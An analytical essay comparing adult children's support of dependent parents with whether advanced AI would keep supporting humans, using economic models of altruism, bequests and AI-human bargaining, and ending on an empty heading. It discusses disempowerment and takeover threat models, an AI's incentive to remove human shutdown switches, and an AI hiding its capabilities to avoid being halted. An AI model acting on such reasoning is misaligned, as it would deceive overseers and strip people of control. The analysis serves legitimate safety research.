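# Whether a stronger agent goes on supporting a weaker one that has nothing left to offer

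## What it means to have nothing left to offer

Parents and children go on helping one another long after the children have grown up. In the United States at least, most of the help goes from parents to children. Parents pay for schooling, lend the deposit for a house and look after grandchildren. Late in the parents' lives this often reverses, and grown children give money, time or a spare room to parents who can no longer manage. Economists and sociologists have long puzzled over why children do this. Cox and Soldo (2004), in *Motivation for Money and Care That Adult Children Provide for Parents*, list what the children can lose, from wages and promotions to their own health, and remark that social scientists can describe these children well but cannot explain why they help.

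If AI systems come to do everything that humans do, humans will be weaker than those systems, dependent on them, and able to give little in return, roughly like an old parent with a grown child. The question of whether a stronger party keeps supporting a weaker one with nothing left to offer will then apply to all humans. Support here means resources, help or protection, whatever the motive.

### A mother at four stages

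A widow minds her grown son's children three afternoons a week, and he drives her to appointments and mends her roof. Ten years later, looking after small children tires her too much, but she owns her house and he expects to inherit it. Later she signs the house over to him. Eventually she develops dementia. She cannot repay him or punish him, and she would not notice if he stopped coming.

The mother first loses her ability to work. Her work was a contribution, meaning anything the weaker party supplies that the stronger party wants. Her wealth is a contribution too, and when she signs it away she also gives up most of her leverage, which is her power to withhold something her son needs or make things worse for him. While she held the deeds, she could rewrite her will. (Economists call an inheritance that depends, openly or tacitly, on the heirs' attention a strategic bequest.) Without them,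 she can still complain about him to his sister or the neighbours, until dementia prevents that. Dementia also takes away her awareness, which is easy to confuse with leverage. A bedridden mother with a clear mind may have no way to punish neglect, but she knows about it and it hurts her. A son who minds her being hurt therefore has a reason to visit, which dementia weakens.

His memory of what she gave him and his attachment to her can outlast all these losses, but she no longer controls either. In *Intergenerational Ties*, Bianchi, Hotz and colleagues (2007) describe an idea from social psychology called the "support bank", which parents put support into early in life and draw on when they are old. The comparison is a good one, except that she cannot sue for what she put in, as a bank's depositor can.

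### Four motives and what they predict

Care is valuing the weaker party's welfare for its own sake. Economists call it altruism and give it an exact form, in which the giver's utility depends on the giver's own consumption and on the recipient's utility. For the son,

U_son = U(C_son, U_mother(C_mother)),

where C stands for consumption. He gives until a further dollar would do as much good, by his own weighing, in his pocket as in hers. Suppose he weighs her welfare a quarter as heavily as his own, and each person's utility is the logarithm of what that person consumes. He earns 90 a year and the house brings her 10. He will then want her to have 20 and himself 80, so he gives her 10. Now she signs over the house. He has 100, she has nothing, he gives her 20, and both live exactly as they did before. The result does not hang on these numbers. As long as he is giving something to begin with,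 the model implies that moving a dollar of income from recipient to giver raises the gift by a dollar.

The outcome depends on how much he cares about her. If he gives her welfare a weight of one twentieth, he gives her nothing while she has the house. Once she has given it away, he supports her on a little under 5, less than half of what she had lived on. He still cares about her at this lower weight, but she would have been better off keeping the house.

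The exchange motive is giving support in return for something the giver has received, expects to receive, or fears will be withheld. The return may come at a different time or in a different form. For example, a son may nurse his mother because he expects to inherit her house, or because she paid for his degree thirty years ago. If he reasons only from advantage, the degree gives him no reason to help, since nothing he does now can change whether he got it. If he repays her anyway, with no hope of receiving more, then he thinks people ought to repay their debts, which is already a norm. Bianchi and colleagues note that some exchange within families may rest on an obligation to repay.

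Norm-enforced support is support that someone gives because a learned obligation, other people's disapproval or the law requires it. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of a daughter who takes her mother in partly because refusing would be worse for her than losing privacy and straining her marriage. A related motive is what economists call warm glow, the pleasure of giving or of being applauded for it. A son who gives for this pleasure may seem to care about his mother, but his pleasure does not depend on how she fares.

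Finally, he may expect to be weak himself one day. By looking after his mother in front of his children, he teaches them to look after him, which economists call the demonstration effect. The help he gets in return comes from his children, so his mother doesn't need to have anything to offer. Sociologists describe a wider pattern, generalized exchange, in which A helps B and B helps C. Cox and Soldo point out that this is risky for whoever starts the chain, because the next person may take the help and not pass it on.

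The table sets out what each motive, acting alone, predicts that the son will do. These are predictions and not findings.

| Motive | She minds his children | She owns a house | She has given the house away | She has dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Support according to her need | Support according to her need; little money if she is comfortable | More support, as far as his care goes | Support continues, since her need is greatest |
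| Exchange, for future gain | Support in return for childminding | Support in return for the inheritance | Only enough to prevent complaints | None |
| Exchange, to repay the past | Support | Support | Support, and the house adds to the debt | Support only if he would repay someone who cannot ask |
| Norm-enforced | Support at the customary level | Support at the customary level | Support; she can still report a breach | Support where a learned duty holds or others can see; little otherwise |
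| Expecting to be weak in turn | Support if his children will learn from it | Support if his children will learn from it | Support if his children will learn from it | Support if his children will learn from it |

While she minds the children, every row predicts support, so researchers can learn almost nothing about motive by watching families at that stage. The rows' predictions differ only in the two right-hand columns. This is also why Cox and Soldo distrust the usual method in economics, which infers motives from what people do, and why they asked people directly, though they are wary of the answers too. Real sons have mixed motives. Bianchi and colleagues observe that younger relatives regularly help elders who are too infirm or confused to do anything for them in return, which suggests that future gain is not the only motive but doesn't rule out the other rows.

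### The human counterpart

AI now needs human labour. People design and build the chips, run the power stations and direct the research, which makes them useful to AI as the mother is useful when she minds the grandchildren. Later, AI might do all this work while humans still owned the capital, including the data centres and chips, as the mother owned her house. Humans might then lose the capital too and keep only the ability to halt AI, by refusing to deploy it or cutting its power. That would be a stronger form of the mother's power to make trouble after she has signed the deeds. Or humans might have no useful labour, no capital and no way to halt AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a bargaining model on the same distinction between an AI's dependence on what humans supply and the losses humans can impose on it.

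The parallel is loose in places. The losses need not come in this order. Humans could still hold shares in data centres that they could no longer switch off. The value of those shares would then depend on the courts and police, and AI might be running both. Humans also would not become senile. They would still know when they were hungry or cold, but they could lose the ability to follow what the systems around them were doing, and so to notice a slow decline in how those systems treated them.

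A son supporting a parent and an AI supporting people differ most in what reason they have to continue once the weaker one has nothing left to offer. The son ordinarily remembers his childhood and has an attachment that grew out of it, while the AI has only the motives its training gave it. For that reason, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby.

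### Why humans might reach the last stage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they cannot run without them, which the paper considers the more important and less noticed reason. Firms need workers and pay them wages, which makes it profitable to produce what workers want. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which is partly why they have schooled people and given them the vote.

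AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes the need for people. Firms that insist on human staff lose business, and states that insist on human officers and analysts fall behind their rivals, so those that keep relying on people tend to drop out. Once governments live on taxes from AI profits, they have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Revolt has always been the last resort, and it has worked partly because soldiers come from the population and sometimes refuse to fire on it. Automated police and armies would remove that protection too. Each loss makes the next one harder to resist, since companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping opinion. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this could happen even if every individual AI system did what its users asked.

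Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax the machines and pay everyone an income would move the problem without solving it. People would depend on the state for their income and no longer have economic leverage over it, much like the mother who signed over her house in exchange for a promise.

The argument's best historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives more on oil or other rents than on taxes and so can heed its citizens less. Such states show what can happen when a government depends less on its people, but they still need people to staff their ministries and security forces. Nobody has yet seen a government that doesn't depend on its people at all. A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

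So far the progress has been quick. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, estimates that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) finish research work without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These figures cover only one kind of work at one company, but that work is used to build the next AI systems.

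AI agents still lack judgment. When the evaluation group METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the popular forecasts run far ahead of the facts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he calculates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark overstate 33-fold the length of task that AI reliably completes inside OpenAI. This disputes the timing of AI's progress but not its direction. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September account of its own laboratory, reports that humans still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On this evidence, humans still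 have something to offer, though less each month.

### Support and its terms

In economic models, a paternalistic giver cares more about what the recipient consumes than about whether the recipient is happy. A paternalistic son might pay for a nursing home he chose but refuse to pay for the flat his mother wanted. She would be alive, warm and fed, possibly at high cost, but would still have lost a great deal, including the choice of where to live.

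Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction for humanity. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy because AI systems outbid them, even though the economy is rich by every ordinary measure. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now, on dividends or a state income, but nearly all economic activity serves purposes that they neither chose nor understand. Nobody starves under relative disempowerment, so it would pass a test based only on human survival. So would a world in which humans were alive but worse off than before AI existed. The motives in the table should therefore be judged not only by whether they lead to support, but also by how much support they lead to and whether the people who live on it have any say in what it is.

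## The view that support lasts only while it is paid for

Economists have worked out how a parent can get decades of help from a son who helps only for gain, and what she must hold on to to keep that help coming. Similar reasoning underlies several hopeful forecasts about AI, in which humans go on doing well because AI, or whoever owns it, will always have some reason to pay them.

### The will

*Bequests as a Means of Payment* (Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers, 1984) considers a parent who has no wish to leave money to anyone. On that basis alone, she would put all her savings into annuities, which pay an income for life and return more than ordinary savings because the payments stop when she dies. But she wants her children's attention, and she cannot buy it with an annuity that leaves them nothing. So she accepts a lower return and keeps some wealth that she can leave to somebody.

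Her threat to disinherit her children works only if they believe it. They won't believe that she will leave all of them nothing, because she will die owning something and would rather leave it to a neglectful child than to nobody. An only child with no rival heir will therefore inherit however he behaves, so the prospect of inheriting gives him no reason to visit. If she has two children, she can threaten to leave each one's share to the other. The second heir could also be a niece, a church or a university, as long as the child believes she would leave that heir much of the estate.

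Bernheim and colleagues describe a simple rule that a mother could use. She sets each child a standard of attention and a share of the estate. A child who falls short gets nothing, and the children who meet the standard divide the forfeited share. If they all fall short, the one who comes closest takes everything. Suppose the estate is worth 200 and she has two sons, each with a share of 100. If both neglect her, either can win the whole 200 by neglecting her slightly less than his brother does, so they will not both go on neglecting her. She can raise the standard until her sons are no better off than if they had never visited and never inherited, which gives her the whole gain from the arrangement.

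The paper opens with King Lear asking his daughters which of them loves him most, so that he can give her the largest share of his kingdom. Lear has enough heirs for the scheme to work, but he hands over the kingdom while he is still alive.

Bernheim and colleagues report that people often accused them of taking too dark a view of human nature. They reply that they mean the model to supplement theories in which parents and children care about each other. The evidence on bequests, covered later, bears on how many families the model describes.

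### The house

*Save, Spend or Give?* (Barczyk, Fahle and Kredler, 2022) models a mother and her only child, who will inherit whatever she doesn't spend. He would like her to spend less, but she ignores his loss when she spends. Both would gain from a deal in which she spent less now and he supported her if she ran out of money, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Once her money is gone, she has no inheritance to offer, and in the simplest version of the model, in which he doesn't care about her, he then gives her nothing.

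A house avoids this problem because she cannot spend it a little at a time or easily sell it without her son noticing. While she lives in it, he knows that his inheritance is intact, which gives him a reason to keep helping. Neither has to trust the other for long, because he helps this month in return for her keeping the house this month. Barczyk and colleagues point out that signing her assets over in exchange for a promise of care would not work, since a child who already had them would be tempted to stop helping.

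They then build a fuller version, in which parents and children also care about each other to some degree, and fit it to American data. In this version, the value of the house as a commitment accounts for about a third of home ownership after retirement and makes families willing to pay 5 to 10% more for a house when the parent is 65. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the survey data do fit the model. Older owners run down their savings more slowly than renters, and their children care for them more often and for longer. Between 1997 and 2013, only 0.84% of American owners aged 65 and over had a reverse mortgage, a loan that lets them spend the value of the house while living in it. Barczyk and colleagues suggest that some owners may avoid these loans because borrowing would spoil the arrangement with their children.

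The mother gains much more from the will than from the house. In the model of the will, she writes the rules and keeps the whole gain. In the simple model of the house, her son makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, with just enough help to make keeping the house as good for her as selling it and renting. Owning something he wants gets her a deal, but how good the deal is depends on who has more bargaining power.

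### Why humans might stay worth paying

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. His reason is comparative advantage, the principle that you are better off doing what you are best at relative to the other things you could do, even if someone else is better at all of them. An investor who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

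AI runs on computing power, which is always limited. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour of work as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. The AI is the better doctor, but using it as one means giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so the human keeps the job. Smith thinks this would hold even if AI became cheaper, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, which keeps raising the cost of using it for lesser work, and rich customers can afford to pay people well.

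The argument works only if AI is limited by something that doesn't also limit people. Computing power meets this condition, since human brains don't run on chips. But people need energy too, so if companies could turn energy directly into more AI, they might bid up its price until people could not afford food. Smith stated this condition in his 2024 essay, but many readers thought he was promising good jobs whatever happened. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed the condition and called for laws to stop data centres taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

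In a 2022 essay from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson favors AI that complements people by letting them do new things. He argues that such AI makes people more valuable, so they remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power at work and in politics, whereas AI that copies what they already do makes them easier to replace. If he is right, people's bargaining power depends on which kind of AI companies build.

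Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, doubts that complementarity would survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. Korinek assumes that robots will soon afterwards do the physical work as well, and writes the economy's output as

Y = A·F(K, L + M),

where A is technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human labour and M is machines that can do the same work. Since L and M simply add together, one more worker is worth no more than one more machine, and firms can keep building machines. Korinek notes that labour has not always been precious. Before the Industrial Revolution land was the scarce input, and most people earned just enough to live on.

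A third hope is that AIs will keep trading with people even after the two are no longer equals. An AI that wanted only paperclips might still get more of them by earning money and buying them than by stealing them and risking being switched off. An AI so advanced that it had no use for people would also have less reason to harm them. Some who argue this way also want to give AI legal rights to own property and make contracts.

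### A model of the bargain

Mohseni tests these hopes with a model of a bargain between humans and an AI that does not care about them. The question is whether such a bargain can leave humans better off than they were before AI. There is one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials there are. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest, 1 − x. The human payoff is

u_H(x) = 1 − exp(−s·x),

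where s is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off, as food does more for a hungry person than for a full one.

Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so the pre-AI baseline is 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s by giving people better technology, which lets them live as well as before on a smaller share of the resources. That share, x_h, satisfies s·x_h = 1. If AI makes resources five times as productive for people, then s = 5 and x_h = 0.2, so humans need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were.

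The AI's output depends on its capability, κ, which is how much it produces from each unit of resources. It also depends on whether humans are still there to help. Keeping human workers and institutions going takes a minimum share, x̄. Below that minimum, the AI produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise would:

output = κ(1 − x) if x is at least x̄,

output = θκ(1 − x) if x is less than x̄.

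The fraction θ is the AI's independence, ranging from 0, where it can do nothing without humans, to 1, where it does not need them. In the example that follows, x̄ is 0.1.

If the AI worked alone and kept everything, it would produce θκ. If it gives humans a share x that is at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the deal only if

κ(1 − x) > θκ, which means x < 1 − θ.

It would never choose to give humans a little less than x̄, because it would lose those resources and get no help in return. Humans, for their part, are better off than before only if x is greater than x_h. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists if, and only if,

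θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

In the example the larger of x̄ and x_h is 0.2, so the limit is 0.8. Once the AI can produce 80% of its full output alone, no deal it would accept leaves humans better off than they were.

| Independence, θ | Most the AI would pay, 1 − θ | Human payoff at that share | Above the baseline of 0.63? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | No, exactly equal |
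| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.53 | No |

At an independence of 0.95, the AI would pay at most 0.05 to support human workers. That is too little to sustain them, so it pays nothing.

The condition for sharing does not depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that becomes a thousand times more capable produces a thousand times more with human help and a thousand times more without it, so its willingness to share does not change. That willingness depends on the fraction of its output it would lose if humans stopped helping. Mohseni therefore wants people to track how much AI still relies on human labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is.

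Better technology for humans raises the limit, but only up to a point. If s were 20, people could live as well as before on a twentieth of the resources. The minimum for keeping them at work, 0.1, would then be larger than what they need to live on, so the limit would be 0.9. At full independence no deal is possible, however productive people become, because anything they get is a pure loss to the AI.

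Competition between AIs helps humans as a second heir helps the mother. If several AIs want the same human partners, they bid against one another until the winner pays 1 − θ, the full value of human help. Competition cannot raise the price further, because it does not make that help more valuable. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Humans would then have only one bidder, like a mother with one heir.

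### How humans could lose while the AI still needs them

Even if a deal that would leave humans better off is possible, they may not get it. The deal they get depends on the disagreement point, which is how each side would fare if bargaining failed. If it did fail, humans could end up with less than they had before AI, because the AI might fight them for land and energy or outbid them. Mohseni writes δ for the fraction of their pre-AI baseline payoff that humans would lose, so their disagreement payoff, d_H, is (1 − δ) times the baseline.

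The model uses a standard formula from bargaining theory. The two sides settle on the share that maximises

(u_H − d_H)^(1−p) × (u_A − d_A)^p,

where u_A is the AI's payoff, d_A is what the AI would get without a deal, and p is its bargaining power. Patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position all raise p. The closer p is to 1, the more of the gain goes to the AI.

With the earlier numbers, θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, any share between 0.2 and 0.5 would leave both sides better off. If they have equal bargaining power (p = 0.5), the formula gives humans about 0.24, which is enough to leave them better off. At p = 0.75 it gives them about 0.16 and a payoff of 0.56, which is less than the 0.63 they had before AI. They accept because refusing would leave them with 0.32. As p approaches 1, their share falls to 0.1, the minimum that keeps them working, and their payoff falls to 0.39. Their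 share would fall to the minimum even at θ = 0, when the AI could produce nothing without them. Similarly, a son who cannot do without his mother's childminding may still pay her only her bus fare if she has no better choice.

Mohseni ran the model at 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A deal that benefits both sides existed at 62.3% of them, but the deal the two sides would reach left humans above the baseline at only 36.8%. These percentages reflect the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts. Mohseni also traced one path along which the AI gains capability, independence and bargaining power together. On that path, humans fall below the baseline once the AI can produce about a third of its output alone, although deals that benefit both sides remain possible until it can produce about two thirds.

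This result holds only if x̄ is smaller than x_h, meaning that people can keep working while living worse than before AI. But if useful workers have to be healthy, educated and free to think, keeping them useful may take as many resources as keeping them prosperous. For example, with s = 20, the minimum share of 0.1 already gives humans a payoff of 0.86, and no amount of hard bargaining can push them below the baseline while the AI needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe states that schooled people partly because they needed them. In Mohseni's terms, those states had a high x̄.

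Humans can also weaken one another's position. If the AI can hire technicians from any of several similar countries, those countries will undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs technicians. Two grandmothers who both want to mind the same children face the same problem, whereas a mother with two sons can make them compete for her house. To have leverage, suppliers must either control a chokepoint, meaning something the AI cannot get elsewhere, or agree not to undercut one another.

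People benefit from controlling something the AI depends on, such as its computing. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people have this control, and they stay above their baseline until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if it cares nothing for them. Everyone else needs the AI's care at a much lower level of independence. But Mohseni also assumed that everyone else had less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the same bargaining position as the 5%, they too would have stayed above the baseline at θ = 0.5 without any care from the AI. So the example does not show that controlling the AI's computing is enough by itself to split humanity in this way.

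### Threats and promises

Humans who had no useful work left might still be able to do damage. Mohseni measures this as γ, the fraction of its full output that the AI would lose in a conflict. For a fully independent AI, a deal that keeps humans above the baseline is possible only if γ is greater than x_h. In the example, humans would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what the AI produces. If they can do 300 units of damage, γ is 0.3 for an AI that produces 1,000 units, which is a large enough threat, but only 0.03 for one that produces 10,000, which the AI can ignore.

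Some threats would not shrink like this. If a switch cut the power to every data centre, the AI would lose everything, however much it produced. Mohseni's claim applies only where the damage humans can do grows more slowly than the AI's output. A lot therefore depends on whether people could keep control of such a switch once AI ran the power grid. The AI would also have a strong reason to get rid of it. An AI that supports people only because they can hurt it would be better off without them, so Mohseni does not count the arrangement as mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides.

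Humans might instead ask the AI, while it still needs them, to promise to share later. They would then face the same problem as the mother whose son offers to look after her if she signs over the house. Mohseni models this problem in two periods. After the first, humans can halt development of more capable AI. If they do not, the two sides bargain again when the AI is stronger. Humans who expect bad terms will halt development, even when both sides could gain from continuing. In Mohseni's numerical example, where the AI does not care about people, such wasteful halts occur in 65% of cases. They would not occur if the AI could bind itself to sharing later.

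A house can secure a son's support for his parents because he inherits it only when they die and can see until then that they still have it. Humans have no obvious equivalent to offer an AI. They would need something that the AI wanted, could not take, and would receive only after keeping its side of the bargain. They would also need to know how strong the AI was, which is harder to observe than whether a house is for sale. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an AI that cared about them could have reason to hide its abilities.

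### Comparative advantage and wages

In this model, Smith's argument shows that θ is less than 1 as long as computing is scarce, because human work then adds to what AI can produce. But humans stay above the baseline only if what they add is worth more than the share they need, so 1 − θ must be greater than x_h. If an AI produces 1,000 units alone and 1,010 with human help, its independence is about 0.99, and it would give up at most about 1% of its resources to keep that help. People would still have a comparative advantage in something, and perhaps jobs, but if they needed a fifth of all resources to live as they once did, they could not earn it.

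*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about wages by a different argument. Restrepo assumes that AI can do any work, given enough computing, and that the amount of computing grows without limit. Nobody will then pay a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. Some jobs, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, might stay with people, but only because people do them for less than the computing would cost. Wages stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, while all the world's computers together perform about 10^21 and might one day reach 10^54.

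Smith expects the value of computing to keep rising as society gets richer, which would raise human pay too, but in Restrepo's model both settle at constant levels. Restrepo also answers the argument from comparative advantage by comparing humans to a very small country trading with a very large one. In such trade, the large country makes both goods itself and sets their relative price.

Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would make as much as they used to. In an efficient market, their work outside the zone must be worth at least that much, or moving them would raise total output. Since workers in the model earn what their work is worth, their total pay cannot be below the old level. Individual workers could still lose, and some workers' wages would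 fall suddenly when AI learned the last task that only they could do.

The proof assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce things. If land or energy is also scarce, the people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for it, and the proof no longer holds. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, because AI would help produce more energy and usable land, and because people own the land and would collect the higher rents. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less sure that workers would gain. They point out that workers already live with partial automation, so a comparison with a world that had none does not show that further automation would help them. They also warn that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

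Restrepo's zone is a place where humans can go on living as before if they reject the terms on offer. In Mohseni's model this is the case where δ = 0, and Mohseni agrees that humans would then keep what they had. An AI with no use for people might likewise leave them alone, provided it could get all it wanted without their land and energy. It could not if more resources would always further its goal. Smith's proposed limits on data centres are meant to protect what people would fall back on, but they would work only if they could be enforced against whoever wanted the energy.

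### What the model takes for granted

Mohseni proves that exchange fails once independence passes a certain level, but assumes that independence will rise that far. The assumption is reasonable if AI learns to do all human work and robots take over making chips and building power stations. It could be wrong if new tasks for people keep appearing, as they have so far. Mohseni also assumes that as AI grows more capable, it gains bargaining power, humans have more to lose from conflict, and the damage humans can do matters less to it. The model shows what would follow from these trends, but it isn't evidence that they will occur.

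The limit on independence would hold under another bargaining formula, although that formula would divide the gains differently. But the limit depends on treating resources as fixed, so that whatever one side uses, the other goes without. Mohseni allows for growth only through what each side can do with its share. If AI opened up resources that people could never have reached, such as energy from space, it could leave humans everything they had before and still hold nearly all of the new total.

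The model also assumes that the AI has aims of its own. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni puts the people who control it in the AI's place, and θ becomes how much they could produce without everyone else. The limit is the same for them. Owners who could run their businesses without workers or customers, and who did not care what happened to either, would have no more reason to pay them than the AI would.

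## The view that support lasts if the stronger party cares

A son who wants his mother to be well has a reason to support her that doesn't depend on her house, her childminding or her power to complain about him. If AI, or the people who own it, cared about other people in this way, those people could lose all their leverage and still live well. How well they lived would depend on how much the stronger party cared and on what else it wanted.

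### How much a caring son gives

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, set out the model of care behind the earlier example of the widow and her house. Suppose now that the son has an income of 100 and his mother has 20. He chooses the gift, t, that maximises

ln(100 − t) + a·ln(20 + t),

where ln is the natural logarithm and a is the weight he puts on her welfare compared with his own. As before, he gives until a further dollar would do as much good, by his own weighing, in either pocket. Here that means 1/(100 − t) = a/(20 + t), so

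t = (100a − 20)/(1 + a).

If a is 0.5, he gives her 20, so she lives on 40 and he lives on 80. If her own income then falls to nothing, he raises the gift to 33.3. Together they have a sixth less than before, so each lives on a sixth less. Becker describes care as a kind of insurance because the whole family shares any one member's loss.

In the formula, the son's gift rises with his mother's need and doesn't depend on what she can do for him or to him. Becker adds that a giver who cares would choose the same division even if he had complete power over the family's money, because he is already giving what he wants to give. A mother who loses her power therefore keeps the support she would lose under exchange, though she has no way of raising a.

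Becker found some support for the model in American data on charity. If people give because they care how the poor live, they should give less when the poor have more money of their own. A study covering 1929 to 1966 found this pattern. Someone who gave only for the pleasure of giving would have no reason to cut back. Becker recognised that people also give to win praise or avoid scorn, but left those motives out of the analysis.

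When the mother has no income, the son gives her a/(1 + a) of his. Even if he cares about her only a tenth as much as himself (a = 0.1), she gets about 9% of his income, however rich he becomes. That is 9 when he has 100 and 91 when he has 1,000, so she too becomes rich if he becomes rich enough. If AI cared about people in the same way, a very wealthy AI would give them plenty even if it cared about them only a little.

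### When the stronger party can always use more

Mohseni reaches almost the opposite conclusion about an AI that no longer needs humans. In the bargaining model, the AI can also care about people, and it then values an outcome at

(1 − α) × its own output + α × the human payoff.

The weight α runs from 0, for an AI that doesn't care about people at all, to 1, for one that cares about nothing else. Mohseni calls this weight alignment. To leave humans the share x_h that keeps them as well off as before AI, a fully independent AI has to give up κ·x_h of its own output, where κ is its capability. In return, humans get the baseline payoff, b_H, which is about 0.63. The AI would rather do this than leave them nothing only if

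α·b_H > (1 − α)·κ·x_h, which means α > κ·x_h / (κ·x_h + b_H).

The table shows this minimum when x_h is 0.2. The last column shows how much an AI with all the bargaining power must care about humans before it will choose to leave them that much.

| Capability, κ | Output the AI gives up | Minimum α | α needed if the AI sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
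| 100 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

An AI that gave equal weight to people and to its own goal (α = 0.5) would leave them 32% of all resources at a capability of 1, 18% at 2, and nothing at 5 or above. Mohseni warns that any value of α depends on the units used for the two payoffs, so nobody could test whether an AI had reached 0.97. But in any fixed units, the required α approaches 1 as capability grows.

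Becker's son keeps giving because his own wants level off. When he is ten times richer, a dollar is worth a tenth as much to him, so generosity costs him less. Suppose instead that he collects stamps and that the ten-thousandth pleases him as much as the first. With an income of Y and a mother who has nothing, he maximises

k(Y − t) + 9·ln(t),

where k is the pleasure he gets from a dollar's worth of stamps. The answer is t = 9/k. If k is 1, he gives her 9 when he has 100, and still gives her 9 when he has a million. If he then learns to find bargains and gets ten times as many stamps for a dollar, his gift falls to 0.9, because each dollar he gives her now costs him ten times as many stamps. He cares about her exactly as much as before.

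Mohseni's AI is like the collector. It never tires of its goal, and greater capability lets it get more of what it wants from each unit of resources. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals, but it requires more than a goal that extra resources always serve. Becker's son has a goal like that too, since another dollar always does him some good. Generosity depends on how quickly further gains lose their value. An AI could have endless uses for resources and still be generous, as long as each use mattered less to it than the one before.

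There are good arguments that almost any open-ended goal gives an AI reason to acquire more resources. But they don't establish Mohseni's stated assumption that each further unit of resources becomes more valuable as the AI becomes more capable. If the AI's goal can be fully met, such as keeping a city's trains on time, the amount it must care about the weaker party to go on supporting it stays below some fixed level.

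Another objection is that growth would shrink the share of resources people need. If human technology improved tenfold while the AI's capability rose from 10 to 100, people would need 2% of all resources instead of 20%, and the minimum α would stay at 0.76. Mohseni accepts this arithmetic but doubts that technology can keep reducing how much land, food and energy people need. And growth alone gives an AI that doesn't care about people no reason to leave them even a tiny share. Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI with a bounded goal would have little reason to harm people who want only to consume. Mohseni agrees but thinks people want more than consumption.

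### How parents get children to care

Becker's model takes the son's care as given. Becker, Murphy and Spenkuch (2011), in *Good Samaritans, Rotten Parent Theorem, Old Age, and Investment in Human Capital*, ask where it might come from. They assume that parents care about their children, that children don't start out caring about their parents, and that a child cannot make a binding promise to repay his upbringing. Parents can instead spend time and money shaping what the child wants, so that he will want to support them without having promised to.

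A child who cares about his mother will later give her money, but he may still gain. Suppose a mother has savings of 20 and could spend them all on training that would raise her son's income from 100 to 130. If he won't support her, she keeps the savings. But if he cares about her with a weight of 0.5, he will make sure she gets a third of whatever the two of them have. She gets 40 if she keeps her savings and 43.3 if she spends them on him, while he ends up with 86.7 instead of 80. Even a selfish mother would therefore pay for the training, a result the paper calls the Rotten Parent Theorem.

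American survey data modestly support the prediction. Among parents with similar wealth and other circumstances, those who had helped pay for college were about 1.3 percentage points more likely to have received over $500 from their children in the previous two years. Only about 4% of all the parents had received that much. But the children may have been repaying a debt, so the figures don't show that their parents had taught them to care.

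The mother who signs over her house and the humans who hand power to an AI both need something better than a promise. One answer would be to train the AI to care about people while they still control its training. In Mohseni's model, enough care also removes the risk that people will halt an AI when both sides could have gained from continuing. Moderate care can increase that risk, because it improves the deal people already have and so gives them more to lose by going on. In Mohseni's example, these halts became more common with moderate care and stopped only when α, the level of care, was close to 1.

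### Maternal instincts

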